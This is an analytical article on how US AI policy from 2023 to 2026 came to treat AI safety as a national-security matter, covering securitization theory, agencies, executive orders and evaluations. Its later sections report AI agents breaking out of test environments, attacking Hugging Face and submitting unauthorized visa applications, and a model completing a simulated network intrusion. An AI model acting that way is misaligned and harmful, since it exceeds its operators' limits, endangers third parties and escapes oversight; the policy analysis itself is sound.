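# AI safety as a national-security matter in US government policy

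## What it means to treat AI safety as a security matter

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Since 2023 US officials have increasingly treated that effort as part of national security. They have brought in defence and intelligence agencies, put more weight on harms that an enemy might cause, and begun to keep some of the testing secret. The change has continued under presidents of both parties, from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 to President Trump's measures of 2026. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the change is an improvement, partly because "safety", "security" and "threat" each have more than one meaning.

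A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission, which makes the weights worth stealing.

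### Safety and security

Computer scientists usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message by accident, which is a safety problem. Alice can guard against it by attaching a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. If Eve alters the message on purpose, that is a security problem, and the checksum fails because she can compute a new one for her altered text. Alice then needs a cryptographic code that depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

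On this account, an AI system is safe if it avoids unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A system can have either property without the other. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI that keeps hackers out but is unsafe because of its biases, and a self-driving car that behaves well until someone hijacks it remotely. A security failure can also become a safety failure, since the hijacker can crash the car.

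Misuse is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model answers. The person means harm but hasn't attacked the model. Lin and colleagues count misuse as a security matter when the user deliberately tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), but they point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 puts all malicious use under "safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of AI safety and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as its example of AI security. The nerve-agent question doesn't fit either example well. For following government policy, the most workable usage is to treat safety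 as the broad term and security as the narrower effort within it to guard against adversaries who attack, steal or misuse AI systems.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what AI security needs most. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Better sharing of threat intelligence came second, and tamper-proof hardware to protect model weights also made the top ten. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as it discloses, and could benefit from the spending it recommends. The experts also wanted threat models for cases in which an advanced AI attacks the infrastructure it runs on, which is the old worry about loss of control with the model treated as the adversary. A security framing can therefore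 include loss of control, though it may well leave out harms that nobody can describe as an attack.

### The British change of name

In Britain, for example, the AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, was renamed the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, namely the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

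Accounts differ on how much this changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek, a technology news site, called it a significant departure because the institute had originally aimed to "explore all the risks", including social harms. These accounts may both be accurate if the scientists had always mostly tested for weapons and cyber capabilities, despite a wider official mandate. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Officially, then, the institute's remit still included loss of control but no longer included bias. Neither the press release nor the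 letter gives the staff or budget figures that would let an outsider check the minister's assurances.

Critics complained about more than the loss of bias research. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI for defence and national security, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger the country. The United States also dropped the word "safety" but did not replace it with "security" when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

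### Securitization

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out a theory of how an issue comes to count as a security matter, a process they call securitization. A speaker, usually someone in authority, presents something as a threat to the existence of a thing the community values, such as the state or its way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, it becomes possible to take measures that normal politics would not have allowed.

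The theory treats the speaker's words as an act, since saying them does the thing, as in making a bet, giving a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes these examples from the 1998 book. The act fails if the claim persuades nobody. Such a claim is only a "securitizing move", and *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the literature, quotes the three theorists as saying that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". It is less clear whether exceptional measures must follow. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that requires only that people can now call for them. In a textbook case involving AI, a president might declare that a certain model puts the nation's survival at stake, Congress might agree, and an agency might get the power to block the model's release without the usual hearings.

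Real cases are less clear, mostly because it is hard to say who the audience is. The review recounts a study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not persuade the public, but he persuaded Parliament, which was the agreement he needed. For American AI policy, the relevant audience could be even smaller, perhaps a few officials with access to classified briefings and the executives of a few companies.

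Other scholars doubt that turning an issue into a security matter requires a speech. The Paris School studies the daily routines of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. Once these professionals handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, with shared databases and methods, all four start to look like a single security problem, and people stop seeing migration in other ways, for example as a matter of social inequality. Ordinary laws can have the same effect. The review's example is the creation of waiting zones inside airports, which looks like an exceptional policy but rests on ordinary legislation.

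This later view fits American AI policy better than the original one does. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is mild by the standards of the Copenhagen School. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions "new national security considerations", praises innovation and disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. But it also has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body. Someone who searched the order only for the rhetoric of existential threat would find little and might miss the NSA's role, which matters more.

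### Managing a risk and countering a threat

The two framings also involve different ways of thinking. A risk is a possible harm that has a likelihood and a severity and need not be intended. Risk managers estimate both quantities, weigh them against the benefits and decide how much risk to tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this method to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, reasoning that people already accept about that much risk in routine living. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should quantify the risk but leave it to others to set the limit.

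A threat comes from someone acting deliberately, so average failure rates are a poor guide to security. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous requests. That may be good enough if such requests are rare and come from careless people, but a determined attacker can ask 1,000 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. Defenders also have a reason to hide their test results that risk managers mostly lack, because a published list of weaknesses is useful to attackers. Officials also find it much harder to defend a tolerable number of successful attacks than a tolerable number of accidents.

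By 2025, American policy had not fully moved from treating AI threats as a safety matter to treating them as a security matter, at least in its vocabulary. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words occur close together (within a window of 15) in policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and "risk" had more connections than any other word. In the Chinese documents, the closest association was with "stability", and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the United States treats AI threats as probabilities to manage. That seems right for the texts they used, but "privacy", "employment" and "automated system" also rank high in the American results,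 which seems to reflect the Biden years. Word counts also don't show whether officials act the way they write.

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of AI Now, think talk of threats is bad for safety. They argue that a supposed arms race with China gives AI companies an excuse to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and to accept more than elected representatives and regulators allowed for earlier technologies. The argument is strongest for military systems, its main subject. It is weaker against a government that only tests whether models would help attackers, since such tests need not lower any other standard.

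A securitized threat may or may not be exaggerated, because on the Copenhagen view an issue becomes a security issue through what speakers claim and audiences accept. *'Securitization' revisited* begins with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, a claim that went far beyond the facts. The same passage mentions global warming, to which states have reacted very differently although the physics is the same for all of them, and presumably some have reacted too little.

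Many people who use the word "securitization" mean it as a criticism. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses extreme responses that escape the control of law and ordinary politics. That is a criticism of the response, and the danger may still be real. A government could be right that a model helps people attack power grids and still be wrong to keep the test results from the companies that run the grids. The title of Wæver's chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* also names the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary politics without anyone having to deny the danger.

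### The agencies

Five parts of the federal government do much of the American work. The Commerce Department promotes trade, controls exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips, and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency for measurement and standards. NIST houses the government's AI testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

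The term "super intelligence" in the latest name covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives for them, and helps outside operators such as hospitals, banks and utilities. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories and maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, so it has scientists with the expertise and clearances for classified weapons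 work. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, runs the armed forces, buys AI for them and oversees the NSA. Since September 2025, the government has also called it the Department of War in official documents.

Executive Order 14409 gives tasks to four of the five but does not name Energy. In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same week, Trump told Energy to work with the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence on helping companies secure their data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

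### What may change

A government that treats AI safety as a security matter may change which risks it focuses on. Cyberattacks and biological weapons fit the framing easily because they involve an adversary. A biased hiring program does not, and Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its focus when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Testing may also move from civilian scientists, who can publish their methods, to intelligence agencies, which often cannot. The government may also gain the use of emergency and export-control laws, which let a president act quickly, often with less court review than ordinary regulation would get.

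Fourth, the government's own use of AI follows different rules in intelligence and military computer systems than in civilian ones, and officials who depend on a company's model may come to see the company's limits on its use as a danger in themselves. Fifth, openness carries a risk, because the published research and downloadable weights that help independent scientists find flaws are also available to adversaries.

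The last is international competition, where the framing can lead to fewer controls on AI companies instead of more. If the threat is that China will get ahead, a safety rule that slows an American company can itself look like a threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that the security framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival", and that hardly any regulation can be defended on those terms.

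## How the framing shifted from the Biden to the Trump administration

When Congress first took up AI as a national-security matter, it mainly feared that the United States would fall behind China. In August 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence authorization act. The commission's fifteen members worked until October 2021 under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In their final report in March 2021, the members warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They asked for far more research funding, a domestic supply of advanced chips and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also wrote about AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and gave chapters to the reliability of the government's own AI and to civil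 liberties. But they were mostly thinking of systems that a government would build or buy. General-purpose models that a company offers to anyone with an account came to dominate the discussion only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Security among other aims

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The first of its eight guiding principles was safety and security, and the rest dealt with competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and relations with other countries. The same order required some officials to write guidance on tenant-screening software while others worked on models that might help someone make a pathogen. The Commerce Department got much of the work on powerful models and announced the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, two days after the signing.

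Biden's executive order already treated the most capable models largely as a security matter. It defined "dual-use" models by their potential to do serious harm, such as by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs.

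The order called for a separate memorandum on national security, NSM-25, which followed a year later. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made AISI, a civilian office, the government's "primary" point of contact for private AI developers. Commerce was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (roughly, a model's ability to act without human direction). The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risk, and other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields.

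Biden used "national security" broadly in this memorandum. He wanted the civilian tests to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression as well, where appropriate. He made it a national-security priority to let skilled foreigners enter and work in the country, and he told the National Science Foundation to distribute computing power to universities and non-profits that would otherwise lack it. One of his three main objectives was an international framework for governing AI.

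Biden also wrote about rivalry in terms that Trump could have used. He warned that a government that failed to act quickly "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and he told the intelligence agencies to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign state could most plausibly disrupt. The race with China was therefore already part of AI policy under Biden. He differed from Trump in thinking that testing would help the United States win it, since American tests and standards had helped other countries adopt new technology with confidence in the past.

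### "Safety" drops out

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal of policy. It required officials to review actions taken under the revoked order and undo those that conflicted with the new policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as an instruction to terminate every measure the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models, but the wording was slightly milder and left room for some of that administration's work to survive. AISI kept working, and NSM-25 stayed on the books for more than sixteen months.

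Vice President Vance presented the administration's new approach to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and warned his audience about the technology that authoritarian states were selling them. He was rejecting a broad safety agenda but keeping a narrower concern with security. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, and three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

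The Commerce Department similarly narrowed AISI's work when it turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet the center's new job was largely national security. It was to test for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It was also to resist foreign regulation of American companies, whereas Biden had wanted to build international rules. It kept almost exactly the role Biden had given AISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government.

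The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows the same division. The plan is best known for its language of competition. It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and the Arms Control Association reads it as a bet that a hands-off policy would win that race. Later passages, however, resemble NSM-25. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it gives CAISI the lead in testing for these risks with developers. It calls for screening customers who order synthetic DNA, a center where companies can share information on AI-related cyber threats, and research into understanding and controlling AI systems. It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

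By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had kept the Biden agenda's focus on dangers that an enemy could exploit and dropped most of its focus on social harms. But it had not treated the dangers it kept as urgent.

### Frontier risk returns

In March 2026 Trump presented a framework for federal AI legislation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) summarises the topics he considered most pressing: protecting children, strengthening communities, supporting creators, free speech, innovation and an AI-ready workforce. Neither cyberattacks nor weapons are on that list. By early May, the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models before their release.

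The main change was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave access to a small group that included large technology companies and banks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls it the first model to trigger panic. By then, according to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. A company's decision to withhold its model gives the government little protection if a competitor will sell an equivalent a few weeks later.

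The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic about two months earlier by declaring it a supply-chain risk, but the White House was now drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that finding and use the company's new models. Officials thus had reason to want a formal arrangement with the developers, both because they feared what others could do with the models and because they wanted to use the models themselves.

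An early Axios report, citing the *New York Times*, described a plan to give the federal government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a draft. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing the technology news site *The Information*, describes the draft framework as voluntary, although intelligence agencies would have been among those reviewing the models. Trump could have signed the order on 21 May, but he cancelled the signing that day. On 2 June he signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409.

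The signed order covers only models whose cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold. The White House's text of the order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which NSM-25 and the Action Plan had both covered. It also omits the word "safety", which Biden had put in the title of NSM-25. The order shifted authority to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which share responsibility for the testing scheme and must consult several other offices, including Commerce, acting through NIST. The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, also had to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and helps to get them fixed, perhaps because banks would be among the first targets.

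The order softened all this by disclaiming compulsory licensing, and the companies seemed content. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each called the order an important step and that Google agreed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded by asking for "effective safety frameworks" developed "through democratic institutions", language closer to Biden's than to Trump's. Fortune (2026) also reported that when officials showed companies the draft testing framework in August, the White House had no plans to publish it.

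In the same week as the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. Most of this memorandum is about the government's own use of AI. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year after that, because the technology keeps changing. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Biden had also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use more AI, but he had put this in the same document as the civilian testing scheme led by AISI. Trump covered military adoption and cyber defence in separate documents, with security agencies prominent in both.

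The Action Plan shows that Trump's officials had already accepted the risks from cyberattacks and weapons almost a year earlier. Mythos seems to have prompted the administration to act on only one of those risks, cyberattacks, which it had previously planned to study. The June order was a response to a particular model's skill. If the administration had accepted the broader case for AI safety, one would expect the order to cover biological weapons too.

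### The intelligence director takes the lead

The problem changed again over the summer, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Other breakouts later came to light, often weeks or months after they happened. In some cases the companies disclosed them only after outside researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters dispatch carried by CNA. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, so they did not fit the picture of the threat as foreign hackers with better tools.

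Trump was publicly dismissive at first. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he told a Los Angeles technology conference by phone in mid-September that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. He did concede that "we have to be careful".

About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, divides the companies' promises into four layers. The companies will monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or accessing systems without permission. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor will check them again, and a committee of independent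 board members will receive both reports. Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing" and "morally binding". The accord has no legal force, though it suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

Crowell & Moring compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. The two are very similar, though the outside auditor and board committee arguably make the newer promises stricter. But Biden issued an executive order three months after the first commitments, whereas the Accord came after an executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing. On the same day as the Accord, Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence." He wanted the term to convey promise and rapid progress, which suggests he was not presenting AI mainly as a threat.

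On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. Trump said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the force's first problem would be reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

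Clayton's appointment fits the move from a civilian to a security framing only in part. In October 2024 the main official contact for AI developers was a measurement agency, and two years later the president's chief intelligence officer was leading on AI. But Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he has pointed to the methods of that commission and of the Federal Reserve as models for AI. Neither he nor any of his three vice chairs is from Commerce. Of the vice chairs, only Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, comes from a security agency. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office.

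The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter requires the final report to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. It also reportedly requires the group to consider whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards.

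Members divided up the work at the same meeting. According to a White House summary cited in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael took incident reporting, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would ensure that companies carried out the Accord. The group commissioned the president's science advisers to study the technology's risks. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

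The leaders were sterner in public than these arrangements suggest. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning to the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action" or a refusal to take responsibility. In their first case, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Clayton rejects the idea that a company can blame its agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Clayton's reasoning is that of product liability, which applies whether or not an enemy is involved.

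CISA was not part of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who thought that without CISA the group could have trouble working with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and water systems. CISA did help to write technical guidance. The day after the task force first met, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break through its operator's limits, without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. It advises companies to respond by preserving the evidence, shutting the activity down, strengthening containment before they restart the agent, and notifying the government. Much of this comes from ordinary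 cybersecurity practice, which two security agencies and a civilian one were now applying to incidents that by definition have no attacker. Loss of control, which Biden's 2023 order had listed as a danger, was thus back in official policy as a type of security incident.

The Justice Department set up its own task force through a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the targets as foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, coordinates criminal and civil cases, and represents the department in dealings with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before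 they open an investigation or bring charges in AI matters, which Bracewell expects to slow them down.

It also took over the staff and cases of an AI task force that the department had created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the policy of "global AI dominance". The same officials now pursue foreign misuse of AI and contest the states' attempts to regulate it. Both jobs follow from the view that American leadership in AI is itself what needs protecting, and that state safety laws can threaten it, as Chinese spying can.

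At a meeting on 12 November, Clayton's group discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share such information, was due to lapse in early December.

### What lasted

Testing before release has been voluntary under both Biden and Trump, and the list of dangers has changed little. Biden's 2023 order named weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. The study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned in October 2026 covers three topics: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The two administrations disagreed about nearly everything else in AI policy and drew on different advisers, so the similarity of their lists is some evidence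 that the concerns come from the technology rather than from either party's politics. However, both relied heavily on the same few companies for information about what the models could do.

Government testing of frontier models no longer covers discrimination. Civil liberties nearly disappeared as a concern, then returned as one topic in the report due in February. The requirement to report large training runs, the strongest legal obligation in Biden's scheme for frontier models, ended with his order, and no mandatory requirement has yet replaced it. If the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, the Trump administration will have returned to mandatory reporting, but companies would report what their models have done rather than how much computing power went into them.

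Biden gave both civilian and intelligence agencies a role, with the civilian agencies leading, and Trump largely reversed that order. The Commerce Department's role has changed the most. Its testing center, which has been renamed twice, still does unclassified evaluations. But the NSA now decides which models need special handling because of their cyber capabilities, and the Director of National Intelligence is the general coordinator.

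### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites the Associated Press' count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts taken from the Republicans. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, mostly about data centers, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

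The Democrats' proposals would move AI safety back towards civilian regulation. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would leave state laws in place and make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Trahan also objected to the Super Intelligence Force, arguing that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

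From January 2027 the Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which may reveal some of what the administration has not disclosed. Passing laws will be harder because Trump can veto them, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought the party might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 votes if every member votes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate even to reach a final vote. The National Law Review therefore expects AI provisions to need Republican support or a place in a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorization act. Using the defence act would give even lawmakers who prefer civilian regulation a reason to present AI safety as a defence matter.

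## Which AI risks count as security threats

Five documents from October 2023 to September 2026 show which dangers from AI worried two presidents. The documents' lists overlap a good deal, and the differences give a rough idea of which risks policymakers include when they treat AI as a security matter. In the table, "in part" means a document covers only a narrow form of the risk.

| Risk | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | NSM-25 (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) | White House Accord (2026) |
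|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Theft by adversaries | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harm to workers | Yes | No | In part | No | No |
| Fraud and other harm to consumers | Yes | In part | In part | In part | No |

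Cyberattack is the only risk on every list. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names a much wider set of risks in a single sentence near the top: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and threats to national security. The Action Plan still proposed retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, but neither of the 2026 documents addresses harm to workers.

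Executive Order 14409 still addresses consumers, but only as victims of hacking. Its text in the Federal Register directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under identity-fraud and wire-fraud laws. Using a cloned voice to impersonate someone's grandson and defraud her may violate the same wire-fraud law, but the order doesn't prioritize such cases unless the scammer also broke into a computer.

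In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the order as continuing "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. "Apparent" is a sensible hedge because Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model already consisted of security threats, namely weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. Policy has since dropped the other concerns that accompanied them.

The national-security framing alone can't explain why bias was left out. NSM-25 was explicitly a national-security document, yet in it Biden wanted civilian testers to look at discrimination and freedom of expression, and wrote that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent". Lawfare, a legal publication, counts harassment among the misuses that the memorandum covers, and the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that agencies had to watch for bias and invasions of privacy. Executive Order 14409, on the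 other hand, leaves out biological weapons, even though they are clearly a security threat. The president's politics, and whichever AI model had most recently alarmed his officials, seem to have mattered at least as much as the framing. The framing did supply a neutral-sounding reason to leave bias out, which is that bias involves no attacker.

Biden's order pointed out that laws against discrimination and fraud apply to AI, and they still apply when a risk is left off these lists. In practice, leaving a risk off means the government has less expertise in it. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring program rejected her because of her race can still sue, but she will get less help from a government that no longer tests models for bias.

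### Cyberattack

The evidence for putting cyberattack first is strong. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older.

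The number of steps in the attack helps explain why the danger seemed to arrive so suddenly. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of single steps will complete the attack only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 96 per cent per step it will complete the attack about 27 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 72 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. But they show how a modest gain in reliability at each step can take a model from almost never finishing an attack to often finishing one.

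The simulation was also easier than many real targets, because no defenders were trying to remove the intruder and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. So the result shows that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network, but does not show what it could do against a good security team.

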